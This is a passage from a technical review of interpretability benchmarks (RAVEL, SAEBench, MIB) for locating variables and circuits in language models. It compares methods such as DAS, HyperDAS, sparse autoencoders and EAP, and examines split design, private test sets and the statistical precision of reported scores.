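The trade-off between Cause and Iso was especially sharp for verbs. On unseen verbs, MDAS had an Iso of 90.2% and a Cause of 8.8%, which is close to the result of not intervening at all. Plain DAS scored slightly higher overall but failed in opposite ways on two attributes. Its features for a verb's past tense changed the answer correctly 92.0% of the time but left the other attributes unchanged only 11.9% of the time, while its features for the definition had a Cause of 12.0% and an Iso of 90.3%.

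For cities too, none of the five supervised methods separated country from language or latitude from longitude, although language and continent could be separated. Since the methods have different training objectives, the shared pattern probably reflects how Llama2-7B stores these facts. Results also varied by layer. For the country features found by MDAS, the Cause score was fairly high from layer 8 onward, but the Iso score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

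The difference between the two splits depends on the attribute. MDAS features for a laureate's country of birth worked on 72.8% of pairs with unseen templates but only 28.0% with unseen laureates. For an object's color, the figures were 61.5% and 19.8%. These gaps would be expected if the search had partly memorised its training entities, but the network might also store these facts differently for different people and objects.

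The pattern was reversed for a city's language, with a Cause score of 51.7% on unseen cities and 20.0% on unseen templates. All seven methods scored lower on the unseen templates for this attribute, so the few withheld templates may have been unusual. Reporting only one split would have hidden one of these problems.

### What withholding an attribute would require

If the organisers withheld time zones altogether, a supervised method would have no pairs labeled with them. It would need some other information about what to look for, and would have to learn how to use that information from the remaining attributes.

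A written description could supply this information. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network that reads a phrase such as "the country of a city" and produces the directions to swap. In principle, one could train it on five attributes of cities and then give it the description of the sixth. They did not run this test. All 20 attributes in their data table have both training and test examples. Twenty descriptions are also very few for learning a general link between words and directions.

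In a weaker test that needs no description, the organisers could let a method train on the country but leave time zones out of the isolation prompts, and then check whether swapping the country changes the time zone. Plain DAS faces an extreme version of this test because it trains on no isolation prompts. Its Iso of 51.3% on unseen cities shows that it often disturbs attributes it wasn't trained to preserve. For instance, its continent features changed the time zone 62% of the time. This side effect is easy to understand, because most time zone labels, such as "Europe/Paris", begin with the name of a continent.

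### Sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 small

Later work has often used *RAVEL*'s scores with different splits. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested four public autoencoders on the country and continent of cities. Because GPT-2 small is poor at geography, they included five solved examples in each prompt. They kept only the 40 cities that had single-token names and whose country and continent the model got right.

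Pairing each of 40 cities with every city, including itself, gives 1,600 pairs for each of the two attributes. Chaudhary and Geiger use 70% of the pairs for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. This split differs from both of *RAVEL*'s original splits. Each city occurs in 79 of the 1,600 pairs, so nearly every test city also appears in training.

They trained a mask to select features, so the selection depended on causal effects, unlike in the 2024 experiments on Llama2-7B. At layer 1, with the country as the target, the Disentangle scores were 94% for DAS, 71% for a mask over neurons, and 73%, 59%, 54% and 43% for the four autoencoders. At layer 5, DAS again scored 94% and neurons 73%, while the best autoencoder scored 70%. The autoencoders provided no clear improvement over the network's own neurons.

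Chaudhary and Geiger split the data randomly to give the autoencoders their best chance. This makes the autoencoders' poor results more convincing, but it weakens the evidence from DAS, because a direction in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, more than enough to assign an arbitrary number to each of 40 cities. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude from the DAS scores that separate subspaces encode country and continent. They may well be right, but ruling out a lookup table would require a test on unseen cities.

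Reconstruction errors partly explain the autoencoders' poor results. At layer 1, replacing the activation vector with the lowest-scoring autoencoder's reconstruction cut the model's accuracy on the country data to 56% before any swap, a loss that no choice of features could have fully made up for.

### HyperDAS and the option of doing nothing

HyperDAS also chooses where to intervene. Its second network reads the description together with the target model's activations on both inputs. It scores the possible pairings of tokens and outputs a vector $v$. Starting from a fixed set of directions $R'$, it computes

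$$R=R'\left(I-\frac{2vv^\top}{v^\top v}\right)$$

This operation reflects the directions and keeps them at right angles to each other, so an ordinary interchange intervention can use $R$ as its features. Sun and colleagues used 128 of 4,096 directions in Llama3-8B.

HyperDAS reached an average Disentangle score of 84.7% across the five entity types, compared with 76.0% for MDAS on the same network. On cities, the Cause score was 70.8% with HyperDAS and 55.8% with MDAS, and the Iso score was 93.9% and 77.9%, respectively. A single HyperDAS trained on all five types scored 80.7%.

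Sun and colleagues did not keep the Entity split. They list 3,552 cities in training and 3,374 in testing, and *RAVEL* has only 3,552 cities, so every test city also occurs in training. The two sets share no prompts, so this test is closest to the Context split. The scores are not comparable with those from 2024, because the network is different and three of the harder or more open-ended attributes (the definition and pronunciation of verbs and the gender bias of occupations) are missing from the data table.

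HyperDAS also ran into a loophole in the Iso score. If the description names latitude and the base input is about the country, the intervention should leave the answer unchanged. A network that can read the base input can learn to compare the two and skip the intervention whenever they differ. It would then get a perfect Iso score, even on unseen cities, without having separated latitude from any other attribute. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid the part of the base input that names the attribute.

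It is harder to judge whether a method should be free to read from one token position and write to another. On city names of three tokens, the standard version usually copied from the last token of the counterfactual city into the second-last token of the base city. If a token holds a city's country, one would expect to read and write the country at the same position. A version that had to do so scored 76.9% on average, barely above MDAS. Nearly all of its shortfall against the standard version came from verbs, and it did slightly better on cities. When trained on all entity types at once, it fell to 54.8%, with Iso above 94% and Cause between 2% and 22%, so it had learned to change very little.

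### Sparse autoencoders in SAEBench

*SAEBench* uses a smaller version of *RAVEL* with three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). It keeps the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the network does best, trains a multi-task mask on 7,000 examples, and tests it on 3,000 others. *RAVEL*'s original splits guarantee that either the entities or the templates in the test set are unseen. The *SAEBench* specification doesn't guarantee either, because it only requires the training and test examples to be different.

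*SAEBench* reports a Disentangle score of 0.87 for MDAS combined with a mask, as an estimate of what is achievable. Autoencoders in the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B have scored well below that. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for one configuration, with a Cause score of 0.698 and an Iso score of 0.736. *C²R* (2026) adds a training constraint that reduces other known defects of autoencoders but leaves their *RAVEL* score about the same.

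Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The Disentangle score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001, so a difference of 0.004 between two single runs would be reliable. Cause was much noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.019, so a difference would have to reach 0.075. Since Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso, the two must have moved in opposite directions from seed to seed. Each seed apparently produces a mask with a different balance between the two, and a developer who compared only Cause scores could mistake this for progress.

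The newer method proposed in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* also trailed DAS, a supervised search method, in all six comparisons on a task involving the continent, country and language of cities. It beat the other published methods in all but one comparison.

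## How does the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark keep part of its test hidden?

Mueller and colleagues score finished alignments and circuits for MIB on a private test set, so the benchmark depends less on developers' restraint than *RAVEL* does. Anyone can download *RAVEL*'s test cities and templates, so its splits work only if developers leave the test data alone. MIB's private set hides much more for some tasks than for others. The private sentences for indirect object identification have new names in new templates, but anyone can work out the private science questions by elimination.

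### Tasks, models and split sizes

MIB has two tracks. In the causal variable track, teams align a named variable with features of a network. In the circuit track, they look for the components and connections that carry out a task. Both tracks use indirect object identification (IOI), two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the color of an object (MCQA), and science questions from ARC, which has an Easy and a Challenge set. The causal variable track also uses *RAVEL* data on the country, continent and language of cities.

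The networks are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. Arad and colleagues focus on pairs of network and task where the network gets at least 75% of the answers right, since looking for the mechanism behind wrong answers has little point. GPT-2 Small, for example, gets 92% of the IOI sentences right but only 6% of the color questions and none of the additions, so they use it only for IOI.

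| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| MCQA | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |
| *RAVEL* | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 (one figure) | |

These sizes come from the conference version of the MIB paper, and Arad and colleagues give the same ones. The April 2025 preprint had 10,000 private IOI sentences, and that number still appears in an appendix to the conference version. For *RAVEL*, both tables list a single test set of 1,000 without marking it as public or private, so that part of MIB may have no hidden test.

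### Fixed counterfactual inputs

Every base input comes with its own counterfactual inputs, which developers can't replace. An IOI sentence has eight, an arithmetic query has seven, a color question has nine, and a science question has four. The private items follow the same scheme.

Mueller and colleagues fix these counterfactual inputs because they largely determine what a test measures. For example, a sentence about Nick and John at a car dealership breaks off after "Nick offered a nail to", and the right next word is "John". If the counterfactual input replaces one of the names with a random one, the test measures whether the network prefers the right name to a random name. That is easier than choosing between the two people in the sentence, and different components may be responsible for it. Two teams that picked their own counterfactual inputs could therefore report scores for different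 tasks.

The IOI data also have the strictest split in the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues collected 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places, divided them into four non-overlapping groups, and generated each split from one group. A sentence in the private test set therefore has both an unseen template and unseen names, a combination that neither of *RAVEL*'s two splits tests. The public test set also shares no templates or names with the training data, so a developer can check for memorised names without submitting anything.

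Mueller and colleagues don't describe such a separation for arithmetic. The arithmetic training set contains most of the possible additions, and a private query is probably a new combination of familiar numbers in a familiar template.

### The variables and their rivals

In the two multiple-choice tasks, a team can try to locate either the position of the right answer or its letter. MIB uses counterfactual inputs that move the right answer, relabel the options, or do both. For the earlier question about salmon, whose right answer is D (pink), the causal model predicts these outputs:

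| Change in the counterfactual input | Its own answer | Output if the position is swapped in | Output if the letter is swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink moves to third place | C | C | C |
| Options become E, Z, F, L | L | D | L |
| Both | F | C | F |

Suppose a team claims to have found the position, and each row counts equally. A swap that has no effect leaves the output at D, which is right only in the second row. A swap that carries over the letter instead of the position is right only in the first row. Either swap would score about 33%, so the test distinguishes the position from its closest alternative, the letter, reasonably well.

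It is easier to score well on the letter without isolating it. The predicted output in the last column is always the counterfactual input's answer, so copying the entire activation vector late in the network also produces it. This whole-state patching reaches 100% for the letter in its best layer in both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. A perfect score for the letter therefore shows where the answer is available, but not that the chosen features hold only the letter.

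The addition task has a similar weakness. The variable is the carry. Half of the pairs combine the base input with a random sum, and the other half flip the carry while keeping the tens digits of the two numbers being added and the last digit of the answer the same. One published example pairs the base input 17+75 with the counterfactual input 11+71. Forcing the carry to 0 changes the predicted answer from 92 to 82, which is also the answer to 11+71. In the other published example, which pairs 27+64 with 21+60, the prediction and the counterfactual input's own answer are both 81.

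If all the carry pairs work this way, a swap that copies the entire answer passes nearly all of them and fails nearly all the random pairs, so it scores about 50%. A swap that does nothing scores about 25%, because it passes half the random pairs and no carry pairs. Whole-state patching reaches 45% at its best layer in Llama-3.1, close to the score for copying the answer. A method's score is evidence for a carry variable only if it is clearly above 50%.

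Mueller and colleagues also give two versions of the carry rule. In the main text, the carry is 1 when the ones digits add up to more than ten, and in an appendix it is 1 when they add up to more than nine. The appendix version is correct. The main-text version would mislabel the 9 of 100 possible combinations of ones digits that add up to exactly ten, such as 4 and 6. The benchmark's code is public, so a developer can check which rule it applies.

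IOI needs a different kind of score because its causal model predicts a number. Wang and colleagues had earlier identified four attention heads in GPT-2 Small (components that move information between tokens) that make the network less likely to repeat the subject's name. These heads seem to use two signals, namely which name is the subject and whether that name comes first or second. Mueller and colleagues fit a linear model of the network's preference between the two names:

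$$\text{logit difference}=0.069+2.018\,p+0.687\,t$$

A logit is the raw score from which the network computes a token's probability. Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is unchanged and −1 if the swap inverts it, and $t$ is defined the same way for the name. The model predicts 2.77 with no intervention, 1.40 if only the name changes, −1.26 if only the position changes, and −2.64 if both change. A submission's score is the mean squared difference between these predictions and the network's actual output, so a lower score is better.

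The counterfactual inputs change the two signals in different combinations. Exchanging Nick and John in the opening clause changes the subject's position but not its name. Making John the one who offers the nail changes both, and doing both edits changes only the name. (The appendix describes the last two the other way round, but the printed sentences behave as described here.)

For *RAVEL*, MIB replaces the separate Cause and Iso scores with a single IIA. Half of the base inputs are about the attribute the team claims to have found, and the rest are about another attribute. The counterfactual input is either a query about a different attribute or a Wikipedia sentence containing a city. Because only half of the answers should change, an intervention that does nothing again scores about 50%.

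### What a team uploads

A team uploads its featurizer, inverse and feature indices separately for each pair of task and network, and it can supply a different alignment for every layer. A new type of featurizer also needs a Python script to load it. Another script can choose the token position for each input, which helps when the position depends on the length of the question. Arad and colleagues treat both scripts as optional, but BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the competition's call for participation, lists them among the expected files.

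The organisers then run the alignment on the private test set. Training is already finished, so the alignment can't adapt to the private pairs. The position script poses a greater risk because it chooses a position for each prompt. On *RAVEL*, a script could look up which attribute the prompt asks about and direct the swap to a harmless token whenever the answer is supposed to stay the same. This is similar to the loophole that Sun and colleagues had to close in HyperDAS. Such a script would work equally well on hidden prompts, so the organisers would have to catch the problem by reading the script.

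BlackboxNLP allowed two submissions a week, not counting those that failed a format check, and told participants to develop their methods on the validation and public test sets first. The competition ran from May 14 to August 1, 2025, long enough for a little over twenty submissions. The leaderboard has stayed open since, and at the same rate a developer could get about a hundred private scores a year.

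### Circuits and their two scores

In the circuit track, a team gives every connection in the network an importance score, or uploads nine circuits containing at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the connections. For each circuit $C$, the organisers set everything outside it to the values from the counterfactual input. They then measure $m$, the difference between the logits of the base input's answer and the counterfactual input's answer, and compute the circuit's faithfulness:

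$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(\mathcal{N})-m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the full network and $\emptyset$ is an empty circuit, in which every component has its counterfactual value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit's output favors the right answer as strongly as the full network's does, and 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one.

Mueller and colleagues plot $f$ against the proportion of connections $k$ and compute two areas:

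$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. It can exceed 1, because leaving out components that push the output towards the wrong answer can make a circuit favor the right answer more strongly than the full network does. That difference counts as an error under the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), which is lowest for circuits that match the full network's behavior, including its mistakes. A method could therefore do well on one score and poorly on the other.

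Both integrals give most of their weight to large circuits. Suppose a method's circuits achieve nothing until they include more than half the network's connections, so that $f$ is 0 up to $k=0.5$ and then rises in a straight line to 1. CPR is then 0.25 and CMD is 0.75, which is about what random circuits score in practice. Circuits with up to 1% of the connections cover only a hundredth of the axis, so a method that finds excellent tiny circuits gets little credit unless its larger circuits are good too.

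The private IOI test for circuits also changed between versions. In the April preprint's counterfactual inputs, a third person, such as Bob, gives away the nail, so there is no correct answer because either Nick or John could be receiving it. In the conference version, John gives the nail, so the correct answer is Nick. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable because the counterfactual inputs define different tasks.

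Mueller and colleagues added a fifth network to this track, a small transformer trained to carry out IOI through a known circuit. Because they know which connections belong to the circuit, they can score a method directly on how well it ranks those connections above the others.

### What outsiders can rebuild

The benchmark's private test set hides particular items, though for some tasks it barely hides them. The tasks, networks, causal models, kinds of counterfactual and scoring formulas are all public, as is the source code of mib-bench's *leaderboard*, the site that accepts submissions.

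ARC is the clearest case. MIB's training and validation sets are the same sizes as ARC's, and its public and private test sets together have as many questions as ARC's test set (2,376 Easy and 1,172 Challenge). Mueller and colleagues evidently split that test set in half and published one half. Anyone can recover the private questions by downloading ARC and removing the published half from its test set. The new positions and random letters in the counterfactual inputs would still be unknown, but a developer could generate others of the same kind.

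Elimination would also have worked for arithmetic in the April version, where the splits added up to 74,012 of the roughly 75,000 possible queries. A developer who generated the full list and removed the published queries would have been left with the private test set and perhaps a thousand others. With the smaller test sets in the table, elimination leaves about 14,000 queries, and 2,000 of them (still one in seven) are private. Random second sums are harder to recover because each base input could have thousands of different partners.

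The objects in the color questions come from an existing question set and a public dataset of objects with a typical color, so outsiders can guess many of the 50 private ones. But Mueller and colleagues chose the incorrect answer options and their order at random, which allows almost 3,000 versions of each question. The IOI sentences are the best protected. Mueller and colleagues generated the private names, places and objects with ChatGPT and checked them by hand. They never published the list, so outsiders can't work out what is on it by elimination.

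Fresh examples measure a method just as well as the exact private items, so the private items are useful mainly for exploiting chance features of that particular sample. A developer who had them could also closely approximate the private score without submitting, which would make the limit of two submissions a week irrelevant.

### How precise the private scores are

The amount of luck available depends on the number of items. If a proportion $p$ of independent pairs are hits, the standard error of a score based on $n$ pairs is

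$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points for 1,000 pairs and 4.2 points for 50. The color questions, with 50 pairs, therefore have a 95% margin of error of roughly ±8 points. For ARC, the standard error is 0.9 points on the Easy questions and 1.2 on the Challenge questions. If the private IOI test set had 10,000 sentences, as in the April version, its standard error would be 0.3 points.

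The number of pairs actually used can be smaller, because Mueller and colleagues discard an item if the network gets the base input or any counterfactual input wrong. On the public color questions, Qwen-2.5 always answers correctly with the usual letters but only 52% of the time with random ones, which leaves at most 26 of the 50 questions. If the private questions are similar, the standard error rises to 5.9 points. Testing each question with several kinds of counterfactual doesn't fully make up for the smaller sample, because a question with an unusual object may fail on all of them.

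IOI has a milder version of the same problem. If the four groups are equal in size, its 1,000 private sentences come from about 11 templates and 41 names. An alignment that fails on one template could lose around 9 points, far more than we would expect from a standard error of 0.9.

Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise than these margins suggest, because every submission runs on the same pairs. Only the pairs on which two methods disagree help show which is better. Suppose one method passes six pairs that the other fails, and the reverse never happens. If the methods were equally good, the probability of a result this lopsided would be about 3%, so six pairs are just enough to meet the usual 5% threshold. Six pairs are 0.6 points on a test set of 1,000 but 12 points on a test set of 50. A four-point gap on the color questions is only two questions, which is almost no evidence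 that one method is better.

### How choosing the best layer raises a score

Mueller and colleagues fit an alignment at each layer and at a few token positions. They keep the highest-scoring position at each layer, then report both the best layer's score and the average over layers. They describe no separate data for making these choices, so they apparently select the best position and layer using the same scores they report. Arad and colleagues also report the best layer for each submission. Keeping the pairs private doesn't prevent this kind of selection, since it happens after the organisers have scored every layer.

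Taking the maximum across layers favors layers that scored well by chance. Suppose five layers all have a true IIA of 90% and their errors on the 50 color questions are independent. The best of the five will score 94.6% on average. With 32 such layers, the number in Llama-3.1 8B, that average rises to 97.6%. On 1,000 pairs, the best score would exceed the true value by an average of only about 1.1 points for five layers and 2.0 points for 32.

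The actual inflation is probably smaller. All the layers are tested on the same questions, and neighboring layers contain similar activation vectors, so their errors tend to coincide. Usually only some of the layers hold the variable, so fewer layers could plausibly get the highest score. A method that already scores near 100% also can't gain much from selection. But selection can easily add a few points on the color questions, where two good methods may differ by no more than that.

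Averaging over layers avoids choosing a best layer, although picking the best token position at each layer can still raise the average slightly. Unlike a best-layer score, the average also depends on how many layers the method can locate the variable in. An alignment that finds the position variable perfectly in 8 of 32 layers and scores 33% in the others averages 50%. A method that locates the variable less accurately but in more layers could get a higher average.

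A cleaner procedure would be to choose the layer and token position on the validation set, then score only that alignment on the private test set. MCQA has only 50 validation questions, so developers would sometimes pick a slightly worse layer, but the private score would be an unbiased estimate for the layer they picked.

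## What have scores on the private test sets shown?

Only MIB's circuit scores let us compare the same methods on the public and private test sets. Most methods do about equally well on both, as expected, since nobody had tuned them on either set. For causal variables, DAS does best among the standard methods, and a 2025 competition produced featurizers that do better. It is unclear how many of those scores come from the private test set. Papers from 2026 mostly report scores on data that anyone can download.

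### Which scores are private

Mueller and colleagues report their private circuit scores in an appendix. The main circuit scores are unlabeled, but they are presumably all public, because a breakdown of the arithmetic results labeled "public" averages to the same numbers. They don't say which split their causal variable scores come from.

Arad and colleagues describe all the circuit scores in their competition report as private. This is probably true of the competition entries, because the organisers ran the uploaded circuits themselves. But the baseline scores in the same table are identical to the public ones in the MIB paper. For example, one baseline scores 2.30 on the public IOI sentences and 2.39 on the private ones, and the report gives 2.30. The entries and the baselines therefore seem to have been scored on different test items.

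Arad and colleagues also don't say which split their causal-variable scores come from. The entries went through the same leaderboard, which suggests that the scores are from the private test set. The baselines match the figures that *Programmable Semantic Interventions* quotes from the latest version of the MIB paper, but the match doesn't show which split Arad and colleagues used. The *RAVEL* task may not have a private set.

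### How the baseline methods find circuits

A circuit method has to estimate how much each connection matters. The direct way is activation patching, which sets one connection to its counterfactual value, runs the network, and records the change in $m$, the difference between the logits of the two answers. This takes one run per connection, which is too slow for large networks. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the changes together from a gradient:

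$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u\to v)=(a_u-a'_u)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on the base and counterfactual inputs, and the derivative measures how strongly $m$ responds to the input of component $v$.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the response isn't a straight line. Suppose $m$ rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 2 on the base input and 0 on the counterfactual input, the true change in $m$ is 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. The average slope between 0 and 2 is ½, which gives the correct answer of 2 × ½ = 1.

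Two variants of EAP do this kind of averaging, called integrated gradients, in five steps. EAP-IG-inputs blends the token embeddings of the two inputs (the vectors that enter the first layer), and the network computes everything else from the blend. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations at each layer separately, which takes longer.

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs did best on average. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, it had a CMD of 0.02 (lower is better), compared with 0.15 for plain EAP and 0.72 for random circuits. Methods that select whole components usually did worse, because selecting a component counts as selecting all of its outgoing connections. EAP also did worse when it used a component's average activation instead of its counterfactual value. On IOI in GPT-2, this raised its CMD from 0.03 to 0.29. This is unsurprising, since the benchmark sets everything outside the circuit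 to counterfactual values.

Exact activation patching didn't always beat its approximations. On IOI, it had the highest CPR of any baseline in GPT-2, at 2.30, but in Qwen-2.5 it scored 1.21, compared with 1.63 for EAP-IG-inputs. In the small transformer with a known circuit, it ranked the circuit's connections worse than a random ordering did. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of changing many at once.

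### Do the public and private scores agree?

These are the scores for EAP-IG-inputs on both test sets:

| Task and network | CMD, public | CMD, private | CPR, public | CPR, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.63 | 1.73 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 3.20 | 3.03 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.08 | 2.04 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
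| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.16 | 1.61 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

CMD never differs by more than 0.01 between the public and private test sets. On IOI, where the private sentences use different names and templates from the public ones, CPR is higher on the private set for two networks and lower for the other two.

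One method's CPR on the color questions (MCQA) seems to be an exception, probably because of a typing error. No other method's CPR on these questions differs by more than 0.06 between the two sets. The private values printed for Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, 1.61 and 1.05, are close to the public values for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, so the row was probably shifted by one column. That shift would not explain the last value, 0.95.

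The drop on ARC Challenge is harder to explain. Three other versions of EAP also fall, from 0.63–0.82 to 0.26–0.31, close to the 0.25 that random circuits get. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because the two test sets appear to be halves of the same ARC test set and the methods found their circuits on separate training questions. CMD for the same four methods also hardly changes. CMD and CPR use different circuits, since Mueller and colleagues select connections by the size of their effect for CMD and by how much they help the right answer for CPR, but a real difference between the two sets of questions would probably affect both. A difference in how the private CPR evaluation was run seems more likely.

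Apart from these cases, the comparison suggests the public and private test sets are about equally difficult. Random circuits have the same CPR on both in every column. The comparison is also a reference point for later methods, because a large gap between a new method's public and private scores would be unusual.

The comparison can't show whether anyone has overfitted the public test set. Most of the baselines come from earlier work, and where Mueller and colleagues describe searching for a setting, they used a validation set. Repeated scoring on the public test set therefore had little chance to shape these methods. Checking for overfitting would require a method developed by scoring many versions on the public set, and its final scores on both sets. The competition entries might have provided this, since the organisers told participants to develop their methods on public data, but Arad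 and colleagues give only one score per entry and task.

### The competition's circuit methods

Three teams entered eight circuit methods in the BlackboxNLP competition. Philipp Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods into ensembles. Their parallel ensemble averages the importance scores from EAP and its two integrated-gradient variants, so errors specific to one method partly cancel. Their sequential ensemble starts edge pruning from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. Edge pruning is a slower method that learns by gradient descent which connections to keep. The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores.

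The hybrid had the highest CPR in the competition on IOI in GPT-2 (2.43) and tied for the highest in Qwen-2.5 (1.88). Its lead over the best baseline is smaller than the competition report suggests. In GPT-2, that baseline scored 2.30 on the public set but 2.39 on the private set, so the lead is 0.04 rather than 0.13. In Qwen-2.5, the lead is 0.15 rather than 0.25.

Weak members can also lower an ensemble's score. On the color questions in Qwen-2.5, the parallel ensemble had a CPR of 0.79, well below the 1.16 that EAP-IG-inputs reached alone, because the other two members were much weaker there. The hybrid scored 1.19. Mondorf and colleagues submitted scores for only three of the 11 combinations of task and model, so it is unclear how well ensembling works in larger models.

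Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they select connections. Because they noticed that a connection's score can be positive on some examples and negative on others, their method resamples the training data many times, recomputes the scores, and drops connections whose scores don't keep a consistent sign. It then fills a fixed share of the circuit with the connections that help the right answer most, and chooses the rest by the size of their effect in either direction. Finally, it solves an optimization problem to pick all the connections together instead of adding them one at a time.

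This entry covered nine combinations. Its clearest gain on the private set was on IOI in Llama-3.1, where its CPR was 2.39 and that of EAP-IG-inputs was 2.04. In the other three networks, the two methods were about level on the private IOI sentences. Its CMD scores were better than those of EAP-IG-inputs in only three of the nine combinations, each time by 0.01, though Arad and colleagues call these scores especially strong. On the color questions in Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.45, far worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. Filtering out unstable connections may have removed some that the network needs for this task, or there may have been too few training questions to tell which signs were stable.

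The third team, Nicolò Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. Their method did well on IOI in GPT-2, with a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02. It failed on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where its CPR of 0.35 was barely above the 0.28 for random circuits. This result contradicts Arad and colleagues' conclusion that all submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines. The scores better fit their other conclusion, that no method wins on every task and measure.

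### How well do the baselines locate variables?

The scores below for causal variables are IIA percentages for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The random directions come from *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, and the last two rows are competition entries.

| Method | Answer letter | Answer position | Carry | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
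| Random directions | 16 (31) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 62 (62) | 51 (51) | 56 (57) |
| Whole-state patching | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Mask over principal components | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Mask over neurons | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
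| DAS | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Orthogonal featurizer | – | – | 53 (65) | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Non-linear featurizer | 95 (100) | 81 (94) | – | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

DAS has the highest average of the five baselines in every column. Across the networks and tasks that use IIA, it leads in 17 of 18 cases. The exception is the carry in Gemma-2, which no baseline locates. Mueller and colleagues don't find DAS's lead surprising, because only DAS learns its features from the causal model's answers, while the other methods can only choose among existing features. For the answer letter, DAS swaps half the directions in the activation vector, so its high score there doesn't mean it has found a compact representation.

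Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, as Chaudhary and Geiger had found in GPT-2 small. In all 16 cases where both have a score, the mask over neurons has the higher average over layers. The gap is 12 points for the answer position in Gemma-2, but only a few points on *RAVEL*. On *RAVEL* in Llama-3.1, autoencoder features average 50% for country and 55% for language, about the same as random directions when there are as many of them as DAS uses. The autoencoders were general-purpose ones from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so one trained for these tasks might do better.

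The continent column also shows why a random baseline is useful. Random directions score 62% for the continent on *RAVEL*, higher than the 50% or so one might expect from a swap with no effect, probably because many pairs of cities are on the same continent.

Nobody has clearly located the carry. DAS reaches 65% at its best layer in Llama-3.1, but Mueller and colleagues found even this score misleading when they examined the two kinds of addition pairs separately. DAS seems to find the carry in the middle layers, at the last token, on pairs chosen to flip it, but fails completely on random pairs. Mueller and colleagues suspect that DAS has found the tens digit of the answer, which always changes with the carry in the first kind of pair. A swap that passed every carry pair and 30% of the random ones would average 65%.

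The network may have no carry variable, or it may store one in a form that a rotation can't isolate. Gemma-2 poses a further difficulty because it writes its answers one digit at a time. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports an alignment at one Gemma-2 layer that scores 46% under the benchmark's rule. The same alignment scores 71% when the test only checks which of two sums the network favors, the one with the carry or the one without. The swap often pushes the network toward the right sum, but the network then writes some third number.

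### What did the non-linear featurizers add?

Lea Hirlimann and colleagues were the only team to enter the causal variable track. Both of their methods modify the step in which DAS mixes features from the two inputs. The non-linear featurizer adds a small neural network there, which transforms the features $\mathbf{x}$ in two steps:

$$\mathbf{h}=\mathrm{GeLU}(W_u\mathbf{x}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\tanh(W_d\mathbf{h})$$

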